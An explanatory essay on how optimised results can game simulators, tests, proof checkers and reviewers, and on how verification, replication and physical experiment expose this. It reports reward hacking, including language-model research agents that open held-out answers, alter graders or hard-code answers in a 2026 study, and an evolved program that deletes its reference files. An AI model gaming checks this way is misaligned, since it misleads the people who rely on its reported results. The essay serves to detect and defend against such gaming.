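# Detecting results produced by gaming simulators, proof checkers or review pipelines

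## How a false result can pass a check

Researchers often search for results by having a person, an evolutionary algorithm or an AI system produce many candidates, then scoring them and keeping those that score highest. The score may come from a computer simulation, a program that checks mathematical proofs, a set of software tests or a panel of reviewers. All of these have flaws, so a candidate can score highly because it is good or because of a flaw in the scoring. Anyone who wants to rely on the result has to work out which happened. The main ways to do this are physical experiment, formal verification, replication and expert review.

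A small example comes from 1997, when Robert Feldt, a researcher at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, used genetic programming to create software for an aircraft arrestment system. The incoming aircraft hooks a cable that runs to two drums, and a program controls how hard the drums brake. In genetic programming, a computer generates a population of programs, runs them all, and builds the next generation by recombining and mutating the better ones. As Feldt (1998) describes in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, a simulator ran each program through a set of test landings and added penalties for stopping the aircraft too late and for putting too much force on the cable, the pilot or the airframe. A perfect program would have a total penalty of zero.

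Feldt expected the search for aircraft-braking controllers to take many generations, so he became suspicious when nearly perfect ones appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he turned to the simulator. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand anecdotes that Feldt co-wrote, explains what happened. The controllers were braking with enormous force, which would presumably have broken a real aircraft apart. The number representing the force grew too large for its place in memory and rolled over, so the simulator sometimes read it as zero. It then calculated no strain and gave the controller a perfect score.

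Feldt's 1998 paper does not mention the overflow. Its results look much more like those expected from a hard problem, because the best of eighty evolved controllers still failed on 392 of 10,000 test landings.

An evaluator is whatever decides that a result counts as a success. In Feldt's case it was the simulator and its penalties, but it can also be a proof checker, a test script or a journal's reviewer. Gaming an evaluator means passing it because of a flaw in it, without having the property it exists to test, as the overflowing controllers did. The term does not imply intent.

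Search pressure is how many candidates the evaluator tested and how strongly the search favoured those that passed. In the published experiment, each run had 1,000 programs and lasted 200 generations, for about 200,000 evaluations. The eighty runs made about 16 million evaluations in five days, and nobody monitored them.

The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a passed check to mean what people think it means. Feldt's trusted base included the computer's arithmetic, the penalty formula, the 25 test landings that represented every mass and speed during evolution, and a simplified mechanical model that ignored the elasticity of the tape and the inertia of the hydraulics. Feldt warned that the evaluation environment had to be free of errors because it was "a single point of failure" that every program went through.

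### Gaming, honest error, chance and fraud

A false result can also arise in other ways, which call for different remedies. A laboratory might report that an ordinary catalyst gives twice the usual yield.

A worthless catalyst can pass a laboratory's yield test through gaming, honest error, chance or fraud. Gaming might occur when an optimisation program picks from thousands of recipes according to the reading of a light sensor, and the winning recipe makes a by-product that the sensor registers as yield. An honest error could be a student entering the sample's mass in the wrong unit, which would have made any recipe look twice as good that afternoon. Chance can produce a false pass even when the instrument works properly. If the laboratory gives twenty worthless catalysts one noisy test each, and the test passes a worthless catalyst 5% of the time, the probability that at least one passes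 is about 64%. In fraud, somebody makes up the readings.

A second measurement distinguishes some of these cases. The lucky catalyst's score will most likely fall back to normal, and so will the other catalyst's once somebody enters its mass correctly. The recipe with the misleading by-product will score just as well every time. Repeating a test on the same evaluator cannot expose gaming, so the evaluator has to change.

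Bad luck, selective reporting and fraud are hard to separate in practice. *Statistical Rigor and the Perils of Chance* describes how pressure to publish may push scientists to run many small studies, measure several outcomes in each and analyse the data flexibly. This produces many positive results, most of them false or inflated. Any one of them looks like bad luck, but a significance test's error rate holds only for a single analysis fixed in advance. Running many analyses and publishing the best selects for results that pass the test, so a false positive is more likely than that rate suggests. *Reproducibility of science* begins by separating fraud from poor design, execution and analysis, but increasingly questions whether the distinction helps, on the grounds that continuing to use methods known to raise the rate of errors means accepting that more papers will mislead. That doubt is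 mostly right for someone who must decide whether the catalyst works, since intent matters for blame and for how far to trust the laboratory's records but doesn't change how the catalyst performs.

### Why selection needs no intent

A selection loop makes variants, scores them and keeps the high scorers. It selects only on the score, so it can keep a variant that scores high without having the property people want. The result depends on which kind of high scorer is easier to reach, and Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the task.

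An evaluator's good record with human engineers is weak evidence that it will hold up under search, which tries far more candidates. Suppose that one candidate in 10,000 hits a flaw in the evaluator and one in a million solves the problem. An engineer who tries ten designs by hand has about a 0.1% chance of hitting the flaw and may use the evaluator for years without trouble. With the same evaluator, a search through 200,000 candidates should find about 20 that hit the flaw and, on average, 0.2 that solve the problem.

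GenProg, an automated program repair system, evolves patches for faulty software and scores each patch by how many tests the patched program passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort, using tests that checked whether the output was in order. The winning patch made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. The tests were designed for patches written by human programmers, who would be unlikely to submit one like this.

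Selection can produce what looks like concealment without any planning. Charles Ofria, who studies digital organisms (small programs that copy themselves and mutate), wanted to stop his organisms from evolving faster replication. He measured every mutant in an isolated test environment and removed any that replicated faster than its parent, but replication rates still rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the surviving organisms were ones that stopped replicating when they met those inputs. So the test removed only the organisms that replicated quickly during it. Randomising the inputs helped, but organisms that performed the rate-boosting tasks only some of the time still passed the test. Ofria solved the problem only when he tracked replication rates down each lineage as the organisms ran.

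The same loop can occur in institutions. In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) argue that poor methods persist more because of incentives than misunderstanding. They use an evolutionary model in which selection acts on laboratories. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* summarises the model as showing that rewards for publishing more can lower the quality of research and raise the rate of false discoveries, whatever individual researchers intend. *Open science and modified funding lotteries* explains that the process requires only bottlenecks in hiring and promotion, where success correlates with metrics that can be exploited. If high output correlates with less rigour, and successful scientists pass on their methods, standards fall without anyone changing their behaviour strategically. These simulations, and the arguments based on them,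 show that the process can work, but not how much of the actual literature it accounts for.

### Goodhart's law, and when a proxy is safe

This is usually called Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The British economist Charles Goodhart made the underlying point about monetary policy in 1975, arguing that statistical regularities tend to break down once somebody uses them for control. Some measures survive years of use as targets, but the adage gives no way to identify them.

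In 2022 Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, put the question exactly, in the setting of reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Write J_true(π) for how well policy π does on average by the true goal, and J_proxy(π) for how well it does by the proxy, the measurable score that stands in for the goal. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

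J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A proxy score and a true goal form a hackable pair if some change raises the score but makes the outcome worse by the true goal. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable, and a search can raise the score as far as possible without making the outcome worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room at 1. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, though the owner would rather have the two rooms clean. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom but forgets the kitchen, the proxy is incomplete but safe, because the score and the true value never rank any two of the eight possible cleaning plans in opposite orders. Wrong weights can also make a proxy hackable.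 If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts clean rooms is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because cleaning only the kitchen is worth more than cleaning the attic and bedroom (3 against 2.5) but scores lower.

However, the forgotten-kitchen proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing has an average score of 0.5 and an average true value of 0.5. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen has a score of 0 and a true value of 1. The first robot now has the higher score but the lower true value, so the proxy has become hackable even though the rewards haven't changed.

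Skalse and colleagues prove that if the search may range over all policies, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must rank every policy exactly as the true goal does, unless one of the two is constant and so ranks nothing. Mixing the best and worst policies in every proportion produces a policy at every level of value between them. If the proxy and the goal place some policy at even slightly different levels, one of these mixtures falls between the two levels, and the proxy and the goal disagree about whether the policy is better than that mixture. The theorem also covers narrower ranges, such as all policies within some margin of the best. An imperfect, non-constant proxy that is still unhackable is guaranteed to exist only when the search must choose from a finite list, and the proof does not show that such a proxy will be informative.

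So a proxy that differs at all from the goal is safe only if something limits the candidates or the search. The paper acknowledges that its definition is very strict and that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". A proxy counts as hackable if it reverses the true ranking of a single pair of policies, however unlikely the search is to find them. This includes cases where a policy that is good by the true goal scores badly, which can be harmless. For example, a dishwashing robot's score doesn't need to reward solving climate change.

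Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and others, who built proxies by hand for a range of environments and found gaming in five of nine settings. They also describe a pattern in which the score and the true value rise together for a while, then the true value suddenly collapses while the score keeps climbing, so an early spot check can miss the problem.

### How often it happens unprompted

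The most direct figures for AI systems that do research come from *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, September 2026), which gave each of 17 language models one complete session on each of 38 tasks. Each model was told to reach a pass mark, and the instructions neither invited nor forbade gaming. The rate of gaming was 30.5% on open-ended research tasks, where the product can be a claim that leaves little trace in code, and 2.9% on narrow programming tasks, which require working software.

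An evaluator assigned the labels after reading the full session record and the final submission. It also had the output of automatic checks for whether the model had opened a file of held-out answers, changed the grader or hard-coded an answer. A reader of the finished result would normally see far less, but such an evaluator can still miss gaming or flag honest work. The scorers in these tasks had known weaknesses, so the percentages describe how models behave when a loophole is available, not in ordinary use. The tenfold gap between the two sorts of task is probably more useful for someone judging a result, because it suggests that open-ended claims need the closest scrutiny.

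### The four checks

A physical experiment tests a claim directly, by building the device, making the compound or running the controller on real hardware, and measuring whether the claimed effect occurs.

In formal verification, the author writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant (Lean, Rocq and Isabelle are the best known) checks that every step follows from the axioms and definitions. The program does not check whether the formal statement matches the claim in the accompanying prose.

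Replication tests whether a claim holds on new data or in a new experiment. Two more modest checks are a rerun, which uses the original code on the original data again, and a reproduction, which tries to obtain the same result with new code written from its description.

Expert review examines the researchers' account of their work. Specialists, and lately language models, read the report and sometimes the data and code, and judge whether the methods suit the claim and whether the conclusion follows.

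### First questions to ask of any result

Each of these checks takes time or money. Five questions, which take little of either, help to decide where to spend them. The answers do not give the probability that the result is true, because that also depends on other quantities, such as how common true results were among the candidates.

1. What exactly is claimed? It helps to write the claim down twice, once as the headline has it and once as the evaluator measured it. "This controller stops aircraft safely" and "this controller had a penalty of zero in this simulator" are different sentences, and in Feldt's case the second was true.

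2. What scored it, and what does the score leave out? Marc Schoenauer, in an anecdote that Lehman and colleagues collect, was trying to infer the layout of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions, and scored candidate layouts by a standard criterion in geology. The search returned layouts with very high scores. An expert who looked at them said that nobody with the slightest experience of seismic data could take them for a solution: they were chaotic piles of polyhedral rocks. The criterion measured how well the waves aligned. It contained nothing about what rock looks like, because no geologist had ever needed to say it.

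3. How many attempts did it take? The count should include discarded runs, abandoned analyses and any earlier rounds in which somebody adjusted the candidates after seeing the score. A pass at the first attempt and the best of 16 million are different kinds of evidence, even with the same number at the end. Speed is informative as well: what gave Feldt's controllers away was that a hard problem had suddenly become easy.

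4. Who controlled the evaluator? The worst position is one in which the candidate can reach the thing that judges it. In another GenProg experiment the score measured how far a program's output differed from a correct output stored in text files. One evolved program deleted the files. With nothing left to compare against, the test function awarded perfect marks to that program and to all the others in its population, and the researchers discovered the cause only when they inspected the programs by hand and saw that they were still broken.

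5. What would be the cheapest false route to this score? Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved small neural networks that were supposed to learn, within a lifetime, which objects were food and which were poison. Some of the best had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. The experimenters had presented food and poison in strict alternation, so a network could score well by reversing whatever had happened last. Randomising the order solved the problem. A person can look for such routes before trusting a score, by giving the evaluator an empty answer, a constant or a simple alternation. If one of those comes near the reported result, the score is poor evidence for the claim.

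## Testing results that come from a simulator

A simulator is a program that calculates how a physical system would behave. It usually solves the system's equations, such as Newton's laws for the parts of a robot, approximately, by advancing time in small steps and recalculating every position and speed after each step. A result can therefore be false because the program solves its equations badly or because the equations leave out something that matters in the real device.

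Engineers verify and validate simulators separately. Roache (1998), writing about computer models of fluid flow, describes verification as "solving the equations right" and validation as "solving the right equations". ASME and NAFEMS's *What is Verification and Validation?* calls verification the domain of mathematics and validation the domain of physics. Someone could verify a robot simulator without ever seeing a robot, but validating it requires measurements from a real one.

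NAFEMS's *Verification and Validation* divides verification into two layers. Developers test the code by running it on problems with known answers, and users estimate the numerical error in a specific run. Anyone judging the winner of a search needs that estimate for the winning run, because the search may have favoured the one candidate on which a well-tested program fails.

A recent search for better solar panels ran into both problems. Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026), in *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, had a language model write and rewrite programs that arrange panels in three dimensions. A simulator then traced sunlight onto each arrangement and added up the energy for one June day in Boston. The best early designs scored about four times as high as a flat panel, but some of their panels hung unsupported in mid-air, which let light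 pass underneath. This was a failure of validation, because the simulator modelled optics but not gravity.

The researchers added a rule that every panel must connect to the ground through other panels, and ran the search again. It again found high-scoring designs, this time with slivers less than a millimetre across and panels stacked almost on top of one another. The ray tracer failed to register surfaces so close together, a verification failure that let light pass through solid panels and be counted several times. After the repairs, the best design collected 2.9% more than an open cube with the same panel area that human researchers had published in 2012.

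### Where the flaws tend to be

Numerical integration, the step-by-step calculation of motion, is a common weak point in simulators. Lehman and colleagues describe an example from Karl Sims's 1994 work, in which he evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks to swim. His simulator at first used a simple integration method that worked well for typical motion but built up errors when parts moved fast. Some creatures twitched small body parts very quickly, and the errors added energy that drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

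Evolved creatures can also exploit errors in collision handling. When Sims selected for jumping, some creatures touched two corners of their own bodies together, which triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. In later work by Cheney and colleagues on soft robots, the simulator saved computing time by using longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. During one long step, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision and pushed them out with a corrective force. This made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. To prevent this, the researchers increased the damping on contact, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator set the length of its time steps.

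Lehman and colleagues do not say how Sims or Cheney's group first noticed these exploits, but in all three cases the movement was odd enough that anyone watching would have questioned it.

Overflow, which Feldt's braking controllers exploited, is rarer in these accounts. Missing physics is common, and it includes rules that designers never thought to write down. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hide-and-seek game in which AI players learned to stand on a box and ride it across the floor to their opponents' shelter. They could do this because the simulator let a player apply a force to its own body even when it wasn't touching the ground.

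A model can also be accurate in one range and useless outside it. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms and scored them with a well-vetted model of the forces between atoms. The search put every atom at the same point. The physicists saw at once that this was impossible and patched the model, but the next search produced a result that violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Presumably nobody had vetted the model at zero distance, because atoms in real carbon structures are never that close together.

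### Watch the behaviour

The first test is to look at what the winning candidate does. In March 2026, a student working on soft robots sent a supervisor a graph of the best score in each generation. The curve started low, climbed and levelled off, as it should in a healthy evolutionary search. The supervisor knew the problem was tricky and asked for a video, which showed a robot flying away because of a bug in the simulated physics (University of Tsukuba, *EC surprising us again*, 2026).

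Watching a simulation can also reveal false results that involve no error in the physics. Sims scored his land creatures by their average speed over ten simulated seconds, hoping they would evolve to walk. Instead, they evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, and some somersaulted to keep moving. Again the collection does not say how he noticed, but anyone watching would have seen that the creatures were falling rather than walking. A real tower would also move as it fell, so no test of the simulator's accuracy could have exposed the problem. Sims fixed it by letting each creature settle before he measured its motion.

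Krcah, who later bred creatures to jump, did notice the problem by watching them. He measured how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some very tall creatures suddenly scored almost ten times better than before, and when he looked, they were tipping over head first and swinging their feet into the air.

Strange behaviour is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that a result exploits a flaw in the simulator. Cully and colleagues used a search to find the fastest gait of a six-legged robot for every combination of foot contact, including one in which no foot touches the ground. They expected that one to be impossible, but the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows, which Lehman and colleagues count as a valid solution. A false result that looks normal is more worrying. A viewer can spot a flying robot, but few people could tell from a layout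 of neutron mirrors that its beam is too bright.

### Check conserved quantities and physical limits

Some physical laws hold for every design, so a result that breaks one is false even if nobody understands how the design works. For a moving machine, a useful check is whether the energy at the end equals the energy at the start plus the work done by the motors, minus losses to friction and drag. The twitching swimmers would fail this check, and the box riders would fail a similar one for momentum, because player and box sped up together without pushing against anything outside.

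*NeutronGym* (Ding and Do, 2026) builds such a limit into a simulator in which AI agents design neutron instruments. Mirrors and guides can redirect neutrons but cannot pack them more densely in position and direction together. The intensity at a detector therefore cannot exceed the brightness of the source multiplied by the detector's area and by the ranges of angle and wavelength it accepts. The simulator rejects any design that scores more than 1.10 times this limit, a check that doesn't require knowing the best design. The check applies only to tasks that reward higher intensity, because in the other tasks the agent has to match a target and gains nothing by inflating the intensity.

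Checking against a similar limit would have caught the solar result. The search instructions confined each structure to a box 20 metres long, wide and high, and no structure can absorb more direct sunlight than enters its box. Under the paper's formula for the strength of sunlight, about 2.2 times as much sunlight enters the box over the day as falls on its base. A flat panel also loses about a seventh of its light to reflection, so even a perfect absorber could collect only about 2.6 times as much as the panel. No shape in the box should have been able to reach a factor of four. Levitation alone therefore cannot explain the score, and some other flaw was probably already contributing.

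These checks miss false results that stay within the limits. A floating panel with a claimed 20% gain would pass, and so would a falling tower.

### Shrink the time step

The simplest method of integration, explicit Euler, treats speed and force as constant during each step. Its effect is easy to calculate for a weight on a frictionless spring. Let the weight have position x and velocity v, and let ω be its natural frequency in radians per second, so that its acceleration is −ω²x. With a time step h, the method calculates

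x_new = x + hv

v_new = v − hω²x.

The weight's energy is proportional to v² + ω²x². Putting in the new values gives

v_new² + ω²x_new² = (v − hω²x)² + ω²(x + hv)²

= v² − 2hω²xv + h²ω⁴x² + ω²x² + 2hω²xv + h²ω²v²

= (1 + h²ω²)(v² + ω²x²).

The terms in xv cancel, leaving the old energy multiplied by 1 + (ωh)². The factor is the same at every step, wherever the weight is in its swing. A frictionless spring keeps its energy, so the true factor is 1.

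| ωh | Number of steps | Energy multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | about 21,000 |
| 0.05 | 2,000 | about 147 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | about 2.7 |
| 0.001 | 100,000 | about 1.1 |

Every row simulates the same spring for the same time, about 16 swings. Only h, the step length chosen by the programmer, differs. If halving h cuts the final energy from 21,000 times the original to 147 times, then the added energy came from the program. A real effect would settle on a fixed value as the steps became shorter.

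How the error shrinks as the step h gets smaller is also informative. When h is small, the total factor is close to e^(ω²hT), where T is the simulated time, so halving h reduces the false gain to roughly its square root. A numerical method's order of accuracy is the power of h with which its error falls, and explicit Euler is first order. Roache treats demonstrating the order of accuracy as the usual way for a code's author to show that the code solves its equations correctly.

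The formula also explains why twitching worked. With the same h, a movement a hundred times slower than the one in the first row would gain only about 0.1% in energy over 1,000 steps. A simulator can therefore seem accurate for ordinary swimming and still multiply the energy of a fast twitch by a factor of thousands.

The tester simulates the winning candidate again, unchanged, with half the time step and then a quarter. Repeating the whole search would only give it a chance to find a flaw that works at the new step. If the simulator sets its own step, as with the soft robots, the tester has to override it. If a controller acts once per step, the tester also has to keep its rate fixed, because otherwise halving the step makes it react twice as often. In some systems, such as tumbling bodies, a tiny numerical change leads to a completely different path even when no flaw is being exploited,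 so the comparison should use averages over many runs.

The same idea applies to other kinds of resolution, such as the spacing of rays in an optical simulator. It exposes errors that depend on resolution but doesn't reveal wrong equations, so the levitating panels would still float at a time step of a microsecond.

### Run a second solver

Some programming errors persist at every step size. A different program, preferably from another team using another numerical method, is unlikely to contain the same faulty collision rule or overflow at the same number. If the winning candidate scores well in the original simulator and badly in the new one, at least one simulator is wrong, and simple problems with known answers can help show which. Even sound solvers differ in details such as how an object bounces, so it is best to decide in advance how closely their values for the claimed quantity must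 match.

Independently reproducing a simulator's results is harder than it seems. Brenner and colleagues first asked a coding agent to reproduce the 2012 results on solar structures. The agent found the original researchers' code online and used it to reproduce their energy figures. The code contained several small errors, one of which made it use the wrong values when calculating how light bends after a reflection. Running the same code again and getting the same results would not have revealed these errors, which the researchers corrected only after the agent analysed the code.

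The search also must not use the second solver, because if it rewards candidates that score well in both programs, it can find one that exploits flaws in both. Even when the programs are truly separate, this test catches only errors they don't share. A ray tracer built differently would probably have exposed the tiny slivers, but if it also left out gravity, it would not have exposed the floating panels.

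### Change the conditions

A false result often depends on a coincidence. In the hide-and-seek game, the hiders got rid of a ramp by pushing it through a wall, which worked only when they pushed it into a corner at the right angle. Small changes to starting positions, masses, friction and sensor noise will break many such tricks. A simulator that uses random numbers also needs a new seed, since a candidate may have won by luck with the old one.

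If a result collapses when quantities in the simulator change slightly, the claim is too broad, though the cause may be a fragile design rather than an exploit. Engineers often vary these quantities during training to prevent such collapses. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a four-legged robot trained in simulation without this variation, using a score written by a language model that was given no instruction about safety. The real robot's forward speed was 0.0 metres per second.

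Another useful test is to submit the same answer to different problems. Ding and Do found nine ways to score in their neutron simulator without designing anything, even though the simulator calculated physics and no language model judged the results. Before using a new family of tasks, they now submit fixed designs, designs that copy numbers from the instructions and, where the task is to match a target, each problem's correct solution as an answer to every other problem. They reject the family if one fixed design might pass more than 20% of the problems, after allowing for sampling error. Four of their own task designs failed these tests.

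Ding and Do themselves found a gap in the probes. In one family of problems, the best fixed design passed only 10.7%, well under the threshold, but a broad class of designs could solve a quarter of them. Testing by variation is generally weak against exploits that still work when the conditions change, such as a tower that falls over from almost any starting position.

### Compare with measurements

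All the tests so far compare a simulator with itself, with another program or with a general law. Validation compares it with measured data, which must come from conditions like those the winning candidate creates. A good match with data from a walking robot is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate for a robot that vibrates across the floor.

This matters most for learned simulators, often called world models, which are neural networks trained on recordings to predict what happens next. They have no written equations to inspect, and their predictions can fail in situations unlike their training data. Dharna and colleagues retell an early case in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned version of the video game *Doom*. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from ever firing and put out fireballs that had begun to form, which no movement can do in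 the real game.

This problem still occurs in robotics. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports that a planner for a simulated robot arm failed because its world model predicted that the arm would pick up a cube even when the grasp missed. The paper points out that better search cannot fix this, because the search already finds plans that the model wrongly predicts will succeed. The researchers ran the planner in its target benchmark, added its failures to the training data and retrained both the model and the planner. On the harder tasks, success rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with one type of world model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another. The researchers do not know when the problem will recur.

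*Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) compared simulated behaviour with that of a physical robot. Its world model let a box jump into the robot's hand or slide towards it as if pulled by an invisible force. The researchers ran the exploiting behaviour on the real robot, recorded what happened and used the recordings to correct the model. They learned from the exploit which movements to measure, and ordinary data might never have covered those movements.

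A simple way to look for this kind of exploitation is to compare the score the model predicts with the score the candidate obtains. *Dream-MPC* (2026) made this comparison for one simulated swinging task, with three training runs and ten test episodes each, and found only small differences. The paper suggests that the method avoided this problem because it predicts only a short way ahead and makes a new plan at every step. The obtained scores came from a conventional simulator, so the comparison shows that the learned model agrees with that simulator but doesn't test it against a physical pendulum.

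Some theory supports the preference for short predictions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adapts the definition of a hackable score by Skalse and colleagues, and calls a simulator exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the reverse is true in reality. Over a large enough range of policies, exploitation is essentially unavoidable unless the simulator ranks every policy correctly. Unlike with scores, a short, fixed list of policies does not guarantee that a safe imperfect simulator exists. The paper does derive a planning horizon within which the simulator meets a weaker safety condition that tolerates some error. As with hackable scores, a search may never find the pair of policies that an exploitable simulator ranks in the wrong order.

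### What every simulator leaves out

The repaired solar design still relies on a partial model, which counts only direct sunlight on one clear June day and ignores the electrical losses that occur when some panels in a circuit receive less light than others. These losses might be large in a structure whose panels shade one another. Another optical simulator would leave out the same losses, so its results would agree with the first simulator's. Shorter time steps or slightly different panel angles would not account for them either.

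Engineers know about those losses and could add them. An effect that no available simulator includes is harder to deal with, because even if ten simulators agree, that is no evidence about it. Energy can balance perfectly in a model that omits a force, and a tester can vary only the quantities the model contains. Old measurements help only if the effect was present when somebody took them. Somebody has to build the design and measure it to find out whether such an effect ruins it.

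## Confirming results by physical experiment

Building a design and measuring it removes the need to trust the simulator. A real swimmer gains no energy from numerical integration errors, and a real cable strains under a huge force even if that number would overflow a computer's memory. The test also includes every physical effect that influences the design under the test conditions, even those nobody knew about.

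Sometimes planning how to build a design is enough to expose a bad result. Lehman and colleagues describe a case in which an evolutionary search produced a lens system that beat earlier designs by a factor of two and met every formal specification, but had one lens more than 20 metres thick.

### The gap between simulation and reality

The reality gap, or sim-to-real gap, is the difference between a robot controller's performance in simulation and on the real machine. Engineers can measure it directly by running the same controller on the same task many times in both and comparing the average scores. They can also send the same recorded motor commands to both and compare how each joint moves. This helps locate a fault, such as a motor that responds later than its simulated version, but doesn't show how much the fault affects performance on the task.

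Anyone judging the winner of a search needs to know the gap for the winner itself. Write J_sim(π) for the score of controller π in the simulator, J_real(π) for its score on the robot, and e(π) for the simulator's error, so that

J_sim(π) = J_real(π) + e(π).

A search that keeps the highest J_sim favours controllers with a high J_real, but also those with a high e. Suppose 1,000 controllers would all walk at exactly 1 metre per second on the real robot, and the simulator's errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second. Engineers who test a random sample of these controllers will find almost no average gap between simulated and real speed. But the top scorer will typically reach about 1.32 metres per second in the simulator and still walk at 1 on the real robot. An exploitable bug can produce a much larger error.

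Engineers try to narrow the gap between simulation and reality with domain randomisation, which sets simulator parameters such as friction, mass, motor strength and sensor delay to new random values in each training trial. A controller that relies on one exact value of friction does badly in most trials, so training favours controllers that work across the whole range. Engineers hope the real robot falls within that range, but randomisation cannot cover anything the simulator leaves out, such as slack in a robot arm's gears.

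An OpenAI team tested this on a robot hand in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018). The hand had to turn a block to one target orientation after another, up to 50 in a row. A controller trained with randomisation averaged about 43 successes in simulation and 19 on the real hand, while one trained without it averaged about 1 on the real hand. Even with randomisation, the simulated score was more than double the real one. The better controller's ten real trials ranged from 1 success to 50, so a single trial could have greatly understated or overstated its performance.

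### Circuits that made use of the laboratory

A physical test has its own trusted base. An instrument records a voltage, an image or a pattern of X-rays, and a person or a program infers the property of interest from it. A search run on real hardware can exploit flaws in that inference, or come to depend on accidental conditions in the laboratory.

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes an experiment that evolved a circuit on a physical chip, without a simulator. Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex in the 1990s, wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. He used 100 cells of a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose internal connections software can change, and allowed no clock or outside components. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the tones lasts roughly a hundred thousand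 times longer, and many people thought the task impossible. A genetic algorithm loaded each candidate onto the chip, played it ten bursts of tone and scored the difference in output voltage between the two frequencies. After about 4,100 generations of 50 candidates, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

Only 32 of the cells affected how well the circuit worked. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them at a constant value. He suggested that they might influence their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

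The circuit worked perfectly across the range of about 10°C that the chip had experienced during evolution. Thompson then heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. At each extreme, the output for one of the tones sometimes flickered to the wrong value. PeerJ's *Algorithms Acting Out*, a short list of such cases, describes the design as working only at the temperature of the laboratory, which overstates the problem.

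When Thompson loaded the same design onto a different region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another candidate from the final population came within 0.1% of perfect in the new region, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The original design also did worse on a second chip of the same type. Thompson's original score was accurate, because the circuit did separate the tones. But the test only showed that the design worked in one corner of a single chip in his laboratory, and an engineer who wanted to manufacture it would need to show that it worked much more broadly.

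In a later experiment, some circuits exploited the score itself. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe an attempt to evolve oscillators, circuits that generate a steady repeating signal. Layzell used ten transistors on a board of programmable switches and set a target of 25 kHz. Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so he also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was only noise, to give the search somewhere to start. For frequencies above 60 Hz the score was

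a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|),

where a is the output's average strength, f its average frequency, f_min and f_max the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings taken over 2 milliseconds, and k a constant. A circuit that picks up a steady 25 kHz signal from elsewhere therefore scores as well as one that generates it.

Half of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits also scored highly, but on an oscilloscope their signals were weak and their frequencies fluctuated rapidly. These circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, and the waves stayed steady long enough to pass the 2-millisecond test. Tracks on the printed circuit board acted as the aerial.

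Even some of the real oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that worked only while he was measuring them, because current flowed to ground through the oscilloscope, making it part of the circuit.

A single camera can mislead in a simpler way because it gives little information about depth, so a gripper in front of a ball can look like a gripper around it. In one example on PeerJ's list, a simulated gripper being trained to grasp a ball learned to exploit the camera angle and seemed to succeed without touching the ball. A camera above a real workbench has the same weakness. A second camera at the side or a force sensor in the fingers would show that the gripper wasn't holding the ball.

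### A laboratory that reported 41 new compounds

The same problem has arisen in chemistry. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported in November 2023 that robots in Berkeley, California, had attempted 58 new compounds in 17 days and made 41 of them. The laboratory, called the A-Lab, took its targets from databases of compounds that calculations predict to be stable. Robots mixed powders, heated them and measured the product by X-ray diffraction. Software then worked out what the product contained. If the target formed more than half of the product, the software counted it as made, and otherwise it chose another recipe.

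X-ray diffraction identifies a crystal from the spacing of its layers of atoms. X-rays reflected from layers a distance d apart reinforce one another only at angles that satisfy Bragg's law,

nλ = 2d sin θ,

where λ is the wavelength, θ the angle between the beam and the layers, and n a whole number. A powder produces a series of peaks at the angles its spacings allow. In Rietveld refinement, a program calculates the peaks for a proposed structure and adjusts the details until they match the measured pattern as closely as possible. A good match shows that the structure could have produced the pattern, but a different structure may produce the same one.

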